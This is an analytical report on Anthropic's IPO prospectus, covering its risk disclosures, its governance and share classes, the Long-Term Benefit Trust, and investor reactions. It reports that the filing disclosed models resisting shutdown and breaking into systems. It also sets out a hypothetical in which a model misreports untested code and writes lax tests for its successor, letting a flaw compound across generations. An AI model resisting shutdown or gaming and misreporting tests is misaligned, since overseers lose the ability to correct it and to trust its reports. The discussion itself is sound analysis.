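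Safety spending can be wise even if its returns are uncertain, because preventing a disaster is valuable even when no customer pays for it. Anthropic also wrote that it believes the market will reward reliable and trustworthy AI. That is plausible for a bank choosing between two models, since the bank would suffer if the model leaked its customers' data. It is less plausible for risks to people unconnected to the buyer, for the reason the founders gave in their letter.

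Anthropic clearly put revenue at risk when it refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because this could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Donald Trump said in February that he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

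The prospectus warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. This is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes lose money for a principle. But the principle concerned what customers may do with Claude, and delaying a more capable model would be a different and probably more expensive sacrifice.

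### Political backlash and Amodei's reputation

Anthropic also told investors that its views on AI safety could make it a political target. The filing doesn't name Trump, but in an Axios article quoted in Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), Maria Curi interpreted it as a clear reference to him. She reported that Anthropic feared being "disproportionately or selectively targeted" and had no plans to change its behaviour.

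According to Stanciuc, Anthropic thought officials might open investigations, apply rules to it that they don't apply to its rivals, or treat it worse when awarding government contracts and deciding on visas for its staff. The company also named several existing problems, including an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and the possible return of export controls. Nolan also lists nationalisation as a political risk.

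Anthropic also wrote in the prospectus that its public positions and its executives' statements "have attracted, and may continue to attract, criticism from influential political figures". Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel". Anthropic said it had backed political groups and spoken out on AI policy, and expected to keep doing both.

Nolan counts Amodei's reputation among the risks that stood out. Many companies warn that they depend on a founder, usually because the founder might leave or die. Anthropic's founder can also hurt the business by what he says in public. His September essay, for example, might do so because in it he told the government and the rest of the industry how to handle AI when Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon.

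Anthropic told investors that speaking out was risky and that it would continue anyway, which is a clearer commitment than it made on slowing down. The risk counts somewhat against the idea that the warnings are only advertising, since advertising doesn't usually expose a company to selective prosecution. The warnings could still attract more customers than they drive away, and the filing doesn't show whether they do.

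### The case for growth

Anthropic's revenue depends on regularly releasing better models. The company wrote in the draft that new models drive customers' usage, and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It released a new version of its Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay.

Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. If that is an annual figure, it is about a quarter of the world's annual output. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter pace, was about 0.2% of that sum. Estimates of this kind usually count everything that all possible customers might spend, including money that will go to competitors or never be spent on AI, so the figure is better evidence of the company's ambition than of its prospects.

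Anthropic's plans included having AI build AI. Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the company's business plan, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such self-improvement. Carpenter likewise finds that much of the filing presents rapid self-improvement as essential to keeping up with competitors.

In the risk section, Anthropic said its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", so misaligned behaviour could undermine the work meant to detect it. Anthropic also warned that a flaw in today's models could spread to the next ones, "compounding across successive versions" in ways that are hard to find or fix.

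Suppose a model occasionally reports that its code works when it hasn't checked. Engineers ask it to write some of the tests for its successor, and a few of those tests pass when they should fail. The successor leaves training with the same habit, perhaps a little stronger, and helps write the tests for the next model. Each model looks acceptable on the tests its predecessor helped write. Outside evaluators might notice the problem, but only if they used their own tests.

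After describing the catastrophic risks, Anthropic wrote that they "will increase as AI systems substantially automate AI research and development". This wording is unusually firm, since most risk factors use "may" or "could". Mowshowitz considers that automation the core of the plan.

Anthropic says the danger grows as AI does more of its research, so investors can't buy shares in the company's growth without also accepting that risk. At most companies, growth is separate from the worst risks; an airline that orders more planes doesn't make each plane more likely to crash. Anthropic says better safety work can keep pace, but it also warned that its ability to measure alignment might decline.

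### Pacing in the essay and in the filing

Amodei's essay and the prospectus describe many of the same dangers, but they differ in how certain they sound and what responses they propose.

Amodei wrote in the essay that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer. In the filing, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration in our rate of development" until afterwards. Both statements can be true, because Amodei was writing about the whole industry and the warning is about Anthropic's own ability to notice an acceleration. But an investor who read only the filing could easily think the acceleration was a future possibility, when the chief executive had already said it was happening.

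Amodei's essay is more alarming than the filing about current dangers. He thought that OpenAI's agents already behaved badly enough to cause a catastrophe, while the filing's strongest statements about catastrophe concern "sufficiently advanced" systems. The filing discloses Anthropic's own incidents, which involved real organisations, but adds the reassurance about the models' goals.

The two documents are most similar in how they describe the basic problem. Amodei wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough without slowing down. Anthropic told investors, in a list of risks that could hurt its share price, that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. This warning fairly summarizes Amodei's case for pacing.

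The remedies in the prospectus are also consistent with those in Amodei's September essay, at least as Mowshowitz reads the filing. Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the industry does so together. Amodei used that condition in the essay to appeal to governments and competitors to join in, but investors reading it in the prospectus learn that Anthropic won't hold back while OpenAI and Google catch up.

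The essay and the filing differ most on recursive self-improvement, which the essay gives as a reason to slow down and the filing treats as necessary for commercial survival. Slowing down doesn't rule out using AI to build AI, so Anthropic could follow the filing's plan at the speed the essay recommends, provided its rivals accepted the same limit. If they refused, the company's stated beliefs would conflict, because it thinks that moving fast is dangerous but also that it would lose to its rivals if it moved slowly.

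The filing also makes it harder to accept Amodei's assurance that developers would keep their commercial advantage under coordinated pacing. Anthropic told investors that new models drive usage and revenue. If so, releasing fewer new models would probably reduce every developer's revenue.

### Was the filing candid?

Mills calls the filing "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control, and writes that no other company in modern history has gone so far in warning of existential risk in an IPO document. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

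Mills and Mowshowitz judge the filing by different standards. Mills compares Anthropic with other companies that have sold shares. The filing is remarkable by that standard, since Meta, for example, never had to tell investors that its product had tried to avoid being switched off. Mowshowitz finds the filing mild compared with what people at Anthropic have said elsewhere. Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, while the prospectus describes this as a concern raised by unnamed people.

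Mowshowitz is right about the grammar of the extinction sentence. His complaint that Anthropic makes alignment sound ordinary also has some support in the text. On one page, the company warns that AI systems "may contain bugs, errors, or defects", which any software firm could say in a filing. But on page 7 and in the founders' letter, Anthropic does not seem to be trying to look normal. Turner finished reading convinced that the technology was not a normal one, and that Anthropic considered ordinary commercial incentives almost certainly inadequate to manage it.

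In the filing, Anthropic is most candid about things that have already happened, such as the break-ins, the attempts to resist shutdown and the failed safeguards, and least candid about what its leaders expect. Liability law encourages this pattern, because a company can get into trouble for hiding an incident but rarely for declining to estimate how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. Lawyers may therefore be more responsible for both the candour and the vagueness than either Mills or Mowshowitz suggests.

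Mowshowitz also accuses Anthropic of playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". The complaint is unusual because companies normally exaggerate their virtues, but a company selling shares has an obvious reason to make its sacrifices sound small. The Pentagon dispute and the promise to keep speaking out on policy weaken his case, but the statement that the market will reward safety supports it, as does the draft's omission of how much Anthropic spends on safety.

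If he is right, the understatement could cause trouble later. Suppose Anthropic finishes a model in 2027 that is likely to be very profitable, but holds it back for six months because its evaluators are worried. Stockholders who had read mainly that safety is good for business could reasonably be surprised, and might press the directors to release the model. They would have little to complain about if they had read in the prospectus that the company might delay a model this way, and what that would cost.

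## Who can put safety ahead of profit now that the company is listed?

Anthropic's directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of them. But neither the law nor the share structure requires them to choose safety, and the seven founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes, so in practice the decision depends on the judgment of about a dozen people. Other stockholders who disliked a long safety delay could complain, sell their shares or sue, but they could not outvote the people in charge.

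### What Delaware law leaves to the directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance stockholders' interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and the public benefit. The statute does not specify how much weight to give each.

It also gives directors a lot of discretion. A court will accept a balancing decision if the directors informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose the directors read an evaluators' report that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If they hold the model back and give up $5 billion in revenue, they have done their duty, because a sensible person could approve of that decision. A sensible person could quite possibly also approve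 if they decided that the safeguards were good enough and released the model.

Directors of an ordinary company can also delay a product for safety, as long as they can argue that the delay will benefit stockholders in the long run. The public benefit form matters most when a delay may cost stockholders more than they will get back.

Two further provisions protect the directors. Owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so Amodei can vote on delaying a model even though his shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. Directors without a conflict who fail to balance the three interests have also not acted disloyally or in bad faith, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from damages for most other failures, so a director without a conflict who got the balance wrong would probably not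 owe any.

At least every two years, the company must also send stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them, then assesses its own success. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have an outsider check it.

### Who can sue

Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance profit against the public benefit. The directors do not owe that duty to anyone else, so a town that lost its water in an AI-assisted attack could not sue them for neglecting humanity's interests. It would need another claim, such as negligence by the company.

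At a private company, the stockholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,100 shares.

The listing therefore made it much easier to bring a suit. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion. Two per cent would be some 340 million shares, worth about $28 billion. A few wealthy individuals can now meet a threshold that only the largest investors could have met before.

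The law lets Anthropic's directors favour safety, but it gives nobody a reliable way to make them do so. Shareholders could sue, claiming either that the directors sacrificed too much profit or that they rushed out a dangerous model. Both claims would be hard to win, because the directors have wide latitude in either case.

Anthropic accepts much of this. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it argues that its legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It created the trust to help provide that accountability.

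### Five kinds of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. Only Class A trades on Nasdaq.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, founders and other stockholders | One per share, capped at 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes most directors | No |
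| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters and on the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so they would win even if every other stockholder voted against them. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce that percentage, because the founders' votes grow in proportion. According to the filing, buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome".

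The founders also own about 240 million shares of Class A stock each, according to Lichtenberg. Together, they own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to use the Class F share's votes. If they can't, those votes split in the same proportion as the Class A vote, so public stockholders can decide the outcome only when the founders can't agree. For example, if the founders are deadlocked and Class A stockholders back a proposal by 60 votes to 40, the Class F share's 100.4 votes also split about 60 to 40, and the proposal passes.

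Class N shares give Anthropic's suppliers no ordinary vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom bought about $1 billion of stock on 20 November but got no ordinary vote with it. Suppliers can still apply pressure through their contracts, and no share class protects Anthropic if it misses one of Google's revenue targets.

### How the trust chooses most of the board

The trust dates from 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described it as a group of experts in AI and ethics who would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. The trust now has that power through the single Class T share, which elects and removes four of the seven directors. The founders' 50.1% wins general stockholder votes but doesn't count in those elections, so the founders and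 the trust can both seem to control the company.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over the company's daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. Both can be right if the trust acts through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) says the company must warn the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops thinks the warning is meant to give those directors time to object.

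The board can check some of the trust's choices. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust names that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees.

The trust controls three seats on its own and the founders control three, so the designated director can decide the outcome when the two groups disagree. The founders and employees apparently can't install a designated director of their own choosing, because the trust still makes the nomination. But they can reject a nominee or keep a director whom the trust wants to remove. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help.

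The nominating committee starts that process, and one of its members is Daniela Amodei, a founder of Anthropic. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt. It counts as a "controlled company" because of the trust's power over the board, so she can sit on the committee even though it can challenge the trust's decisions.

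### Who the trustees are

Four of the trust's five seats were occupied when Anthropic filed in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, although the prospectus lists it first among the kinds of expertise trustees are meant to have. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support his view. Bernanke, for example, knows how to make an unpopular decision under uncertainty, but he would depend on others to tell him whether a model was deceiving its testers.

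The trustees own no Anthropic stock, which makes them more disinterested than anyone else with power over the company, but they still have some personal stake in it. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and that one of them, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the founders.

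Trustees choose their own successors, but the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

### When the founders leave

Founder control can last a long time. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. After ten years, the founders may also choose to end their control.

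As founders leave, fewer people control the majority. With seven founders, four must agree on how to cast their 50.1% of the vote. If only three remain, two are enough, and those two could be Dario and Daniela Amodei. Public stockholders would have no more say than now unless the remaining founders disagreed.

Once the Class F share is gone, the trust becomes the most powerful body in the company. The board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so an outsider attempting a takeover could replace only about a third of it in any year. According to 凤凰网, the trust continues until holders of 85% of the common vote decide to end it or it withdraws with the board's approval.

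*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. A low threshold would have made the trust weak, but 85% is hard to reach because many small stockholders never vote and any group with more than 15% could block a change.

Some scholars worry about the opposite problem, that guardians of a company's mission are too hard to remove. They call this the "Ben & Jerry's risk" in an academic paper that Fortune (2026) reported on in June. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. Such guardians may harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Anthropic's trustees could do both, for instance by blocking a model that was sensible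 to release until a less careful rival had taken Anthropic's customers.

### A six-month delay

Consider again the profitable model of 2027 that worried evaluators want to hold back for six months.

Amodei and his staff could probably delay the release without asking anyone, and the prospectus apparently doesn't require them to ask the board before releasing it either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" for such a decision to go to the directors. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell, who both hold trust seats. They can ask hard questions, but management makes the decision unless the directors insist on making it themselves.

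With all seven board seats filled, four votes are enough to approve the delay. The trust's four directors could therefore approve it even if all three directors elected by the founders opposed it. The founders could not use their 50.1% of the stockholder vote to reverse the decision, because the law leaves the management of the company to the board. They could replace their own three directors, but they would still be one vote short of a majority.

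The trust is in a weaker position if the designated director sides with the founders, because the vote is then four to three in favor of selling the model. The trust could try to replace that director, but the nominating committee could refuse and ask the employees, whose shares might rise in value if the model is released.

An empty seat weakens the trust further. When Anthropic filed publicly, one of the trust's four board seats had been vacant since May, so the board had six members and could split three to three. Loops found that under the certificate in force in early October, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule remained in force after the listing, Amodei could decide tied votes until the trust filled the seat.

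An outside investor who opposed the delay could do little about it. She could propose a resolution, but the founders would defeat it. She could sue if she and her allies owned about 24,100 shares, but she would have to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or acted irrationally. The six-month delay would probably be over before a court decided. If the prospectus had misled her about such delays, she might have a better claim under securities law. She could also sell her shares. An investor who wanted a longer delay would have the same options.

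Under an agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's filing gives no single body such an explicit power. This is an advantage for OpenAI on paper, but its chief executive normally decides whether a model is safe enough, and many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board.

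OpenAI's history also shows that formal powers may have little effect in practice. Its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. After employees revolted and investors applied pressure, he returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were due to leave. An independent review found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety. Still, the directors had the legal right to dismiss him and could not keep him out. OpenAI's employees had no vote on the matter, whereas Anthropic's would have one over the designated seat, so their views matter.

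### The employees' money

Anthropic's staff own a lot of its stock, and a safety delay could cost them more than a year's salary. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company offers senior software engineers base pay of $320,000 to $405,000. An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 10%. She may still think the delay is right, but she has a strong financial reason to hope that the safety evaluators are wrong.

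A 10% fall from the offering price would cost each founder about $2 billion on paper. If the founders keep their pledge to give away 80% of their equity, charities would bear most of that loss. They would remain extremely rich either way, so another billion dollars may influence them less than half a million influences an engineer with a mortgage.

Anthropic's leaders were evidently worried about this before the listing. Fore cites an Axios report that Anthropic interviewers were asking job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered "I would not be happy" and wanted to do good while building a sustainable business.

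The question shows that the company had thought about an extreme outcome and wanted recruits to think about it too, but it is a poor test of what they would do. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching before interviews, and a coach could easily supply a suitable answer to a question that has been in the press. Candidates also answer before they own any shares. The candidate on Blind may have been more honest than most, and a company that rejected people for such honesty would end up hiring people who are better at pretending.

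### The split with the safety movement

The kind of person who works at Anthropic has probably also changed. In its early years, most of its employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. Nolan reported in November that its staff had since grown to more than 5,000. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told her that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

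Five people are too few to represent 5,000, and former employees may be more critical than those who stayed. But their account fits what usually happens when a company grows this fast, because a small research community can't supply thousands of salespeople and engineers. Class E gives these newer employees votes too, so the growth could change how the staff would vote in a dispute between the founders and the trust.

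Some outsiders who once sympathised with Anthropic have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned in September, was one of them.

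Adler, who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, was reporting other people's opinions, not measuring how dangerous Anthropic is. But the argument behind such remarks doesn't depend on Anthropic being careless, because a company more careful than its rivals could still be the most likely to cause a disaster if it were the first to build a dangerous system. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the company remained true to its aim of putting "safety and humans at the center", which doesn't address that argument.

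The split may also make it harder for Anthropic's trust to recruit the members it needs, people who understand the risks and are willing to oppose the founders. Critics in the safety movement are obvious candidates, but fewer may accept a seat if they think the company itself is the threat.

### Safety's shield or the founders'?

Anthropic argues that founders who care about its mission need protection from investors who may not. The filing calls the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". On this account, the Class F share stops investors from forcing out a chief executive who delays a model, and the trust acts as a check on the founders.

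Even without the Class F share, the trust would keep investors from controlling the board, because it would elect four directors and Class A stockholders would elect three. The share gives the founders control over those three seats and over other stockholder votes, including votes on a sale of the company. Protection against a hostile buyer is a good safety reason for the share, but it also keeps the founders from being outvoted on matters unrelated to safety, such as their own pay.

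Before the listing, according to loops, common stockholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred stock, a class for private investors, elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The founders' share now decides all three seats. Weinberg and Pau wrote in August that the company planned to give the founders new voting rights to balance the trust's powers, and The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that it was asking stockholders to approve them. If the aim was to balance the trust, the new rights were meant to do more than keep out impatient investors.

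Founder control is also common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. Anthropic's founders could have wanted similar control even if they had no concern for AI safety, and the Class F share would work the same way if they lost interest in safety.

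The trust is harder to explain as self-interest. Three years before the listing, the founders gave a majority of board seats to people who own no stock, which they would hardly have done if they only wanted power. The trust is the only part of the structure that could protect safety from the founders. Its weaknesses are the designated seat, the long vacancy and the shortage of AI safety specialists. The trustees can remedy the last two through their appointments.

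For now, investors are a smaller threat to a safety delay than the September coverage suggested, as long as the founders want the delay. If the founders wanted to go faster, the trust would need all four of its directors to keep supporting the delay, and one of them would hold the seat partly because a committee that includes a founder had consented.

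## How did investors respond to the warnings?

Some money managers wanted Amodei to stop talking about catastrophe, but Anthropic still sold its shares for more than it first proposed. The price is poor evidence of whether buyers believed him. An investor can take the danger seriously and still have good reason to buy, because the shares only matter if people survive.

### Complaints before the sale

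In August, with the listing expected as early as September, The Information reported that Amodei's leadership frustrated some investors. Earlier in the year, a director had suggested a publicity campaign about AI's benefits in areas such as drug discovery. According to a person present, Amodei refused because "the stakes here are more existential". In July, Anthropic ran a television commercial during the World Cup that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones.

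Amodei was about to meet several large asset managers, some of whom hoped he would stop dwelling on existential risk. One fund manager who had met the company wished he would stop scaring everybody, according to Z Finance's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of the original report. It isn't clear whether any of them pressed him to change. Existing investors complained privately that his campaign for stricter regulation was hurting the company and the industry, and several said they had almost no influence over him. Before investing, one had noted the unusual risk that Amodei might not care about making money.

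None of this shows that investors thought the warnings were false. A fund manager who believed them would also want Amodei to talk less about extinction if such talk frightened other investors.

The entrepreneur Eric Ries, who has advised Amodei on corporate governance, expected trouble later. He argued that investors have great power because Anthropic has to keep them happy to go on raising money for expensive chips. He wondered what would happen once the share price fell.

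### What analysts said in September

In the second week of September, after Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction, Peck asked Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Sarma said "No" and added that it didn't necessarily come up in meetings (Peck, 2026, *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*).

Mandeep Singh, head of technology research at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments have to buy AI to defend themselves if the threat from AI is serious enough. A bank that could do without a better chatbot would still need protection from AI-driven break-ins. Singh said the attention was "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow".

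Others worried about more ordinary losses. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried far less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a good part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said some people feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute their own.

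The investor David Sacks went further and said the share sale "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). But Sacks had long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, so his demand is weak evidence that investors were alarmed.

On the day Peck's article appeared, Semafor published its piece on pricing the end of the world, a list of spoof risk factors. In one, Semafor invited investors to estimate the "terminal value" of Anthropic's assets, then regretted the word "terminal". Analysts use the term for the part of a valuation that covers all profits after the years they forecast in detail. Investors who value a company that is still losing money at more than a trillion dollars are mostly paying for profits many years away, which are the profits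 a catastrophe is most likely to prevent.

### Reactions to the filing

US stocks rose on 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, after several weeks of declines. *Anthropic's IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears* (Lim, 2026) credits the filing with the rise. Analysts in Singapore told Lim they welcomed the long risk section. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought such disclosures would do more good than harm in the long run, because they show that managers know about the risks. An analyst at Phillip Securities Research thought the disclosures would help investors judge dangers that are hard to quantify, but could also bring closer attention from regulators.

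Kenneth Goh of UOB Kay Hian could not recall another major American prospectus that warned of existential risk from the company's own product. He compared Anthropic's warning with Uber's 2019 disclosure that one of its self-driving vehicles had killed a pedestrian. Uber was describing something that had already happened, so its disclosure is closer to Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins than to its warning about humanity. All three analysts work for firms that sell investment services, which gives them a mild reason to welcome a popular share sale.

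Lim also reports that investors might demand a higher risk premium from AI companies in the near term. A risk premium is the extra return investors want for holding a risky asset, and it lowers the price they will pay. If a share will probably be worth $110 in a year, a buyer who wants a 10% return will pay $100 today, while one who wants 15% will pay about $96. The warnings could have reduced Anthropic's share price in this way, but Lim's reasons for a higher premium are misuse, cybersecurity and regulation, not extinction.

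### On the roadshow

Most roadshow meetings are private, so there is little public record of what executives told investors. At an event hosted by JPMorgan Chase, one of the lead banks selling the shares, Amodei told the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, that "we're very paranoid" about AI safety, according to AFP's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026).

Paranoia about safety may reassure customers and investors. It is a more comfortable message than the September essay's call to slow down. Amodei's roadshow video also presented the dangers as something Anthropic could manage.

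In a post quoted by Direct Message News, Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage". He said the boasting happened in private, but Anthropic stated in its public prospectus that it considered self-improvement essential to its business. His complaint about the difference in tone is therefore more convincing than his suggestion of secrecy.

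At the opening bell on 19 November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026) also reported his promise not to let business or political pressure set the pace of development. Investors in the offering had agreed to the price the night before, but those who bought on the exchange that day could have taken his promise into account. The first of them paid $111.50 a share.

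### The sale in figures

In mid-September, The Irish Times and Randall's (2026) *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* both put Anthropic's prospective valuation at $2 trillion. By late October, forecasts ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Lim. Anthropic then sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion before the banks used their option to buy more shares.

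| Date | Price per share | Compared with the offer | Implied value of the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 November, proposed range | $70 to $78 | 6% to 16% lower | $1.3 to $1.4 trillion |
| 18 November, offer price | $83 | | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% higher | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% higher | $1.8 trillion |
| Within a week of listing | Below $83 | Lower | Below $1.5 trillion |
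| 4 December | About $120 | About 45% higher | $2.2 trillion |

The last column is based on about 18 billion shares, the count used for the $1.5 trillion valuation. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, by Thomas Terrats in Fortune, reports the fall below the offer price, and another Fortune article reports the December figure. By the first evening, investors who got shares at $83 had gained about $13.9 billion on paper, while anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13%.

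Anthropic therefore faced Ries's question about a falling price within days. The test was mild because the company had just raised more than $100 billion and did not urgently need more from investors.

The price moved far more in two weeks than anyone's estimate of the danger probably did. Christopher Smart, an economic adviser in the Obama administration, offers other explanations in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arzı ve yeni kritik sınav*. Markets were turbulent, and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had resigned and then returned. Anthropic's annualized revenue had also risen from $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later. Smart thought investors mainly wanted to know whether revenue would grow quickly enough to cover about $900 billion in commitments.

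In September, Palihapitiya predicted that investors would demand a substantial discount if the warnings were true. The offer price valued Anthropic at a quarter less than the $2 trillion in that month's headlines, but there are other possible reasons for the gap. The $2 trillion figure was never an offer, technology shares had fallen in the meantime, and banks usually price a new share below what they expect it to trade for. By 4 December the company was worth more than $2 trillion, although Amodei had repeated his warnings four days earlier, so any discount for the risks he described was small or brief.

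The price also doesn't reflect the views of investors whom the warnings put off. Anthropic sold only about 6% of the company, so it needed only enough buyers for that portion. A pension fund manager who found the prospectus terrifying and bought nothing had little effect on the price.

### Disbelief, profits first or powerful products

Investors may not have believed the warnings. Smart writes that they could dismiss the alarming passages in the filing as the work of overcautious lawyers, although Amodei gives much the same warnings in his own name. Sarma's "No" shows that investors weren't asking about the danger, but not that they disbelieved it. They might have believed in it and still not asked if the answer wouldn't change what they bought.

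Other investors may have believed the warnings but expected to make money before any catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade comes to about 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. An investor who plans to sell after two years would then face about a 2% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe before she sells, whether or not she buys the shares. If she expects them to rise 20% a year, she can accept Hubinger's estimate and still buy.

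Refusing to buy shares would not make an individual investor noticeably safer from AI, because somebody else would buy them. But if most investors refused, AI companies could not pay for their data centres. Anthropic uses similar reasoning when it argues that rivals would build powerful AI without it, and its argument has the same weakness.

Singh's argument supports the remaining possibility, that investors saw the warnings as a sign of powerful products. These investors have to believe Amodei that Claude is becoming extremely capable, but not that Anthropic might lose control of it. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can also find the flaws that the hospital needs to fix, and the hospital will pay for that. If most buyers think this way, the shares should rise when Anthropic announces an alarming new ability and fall when a model does serious damage without being told to.

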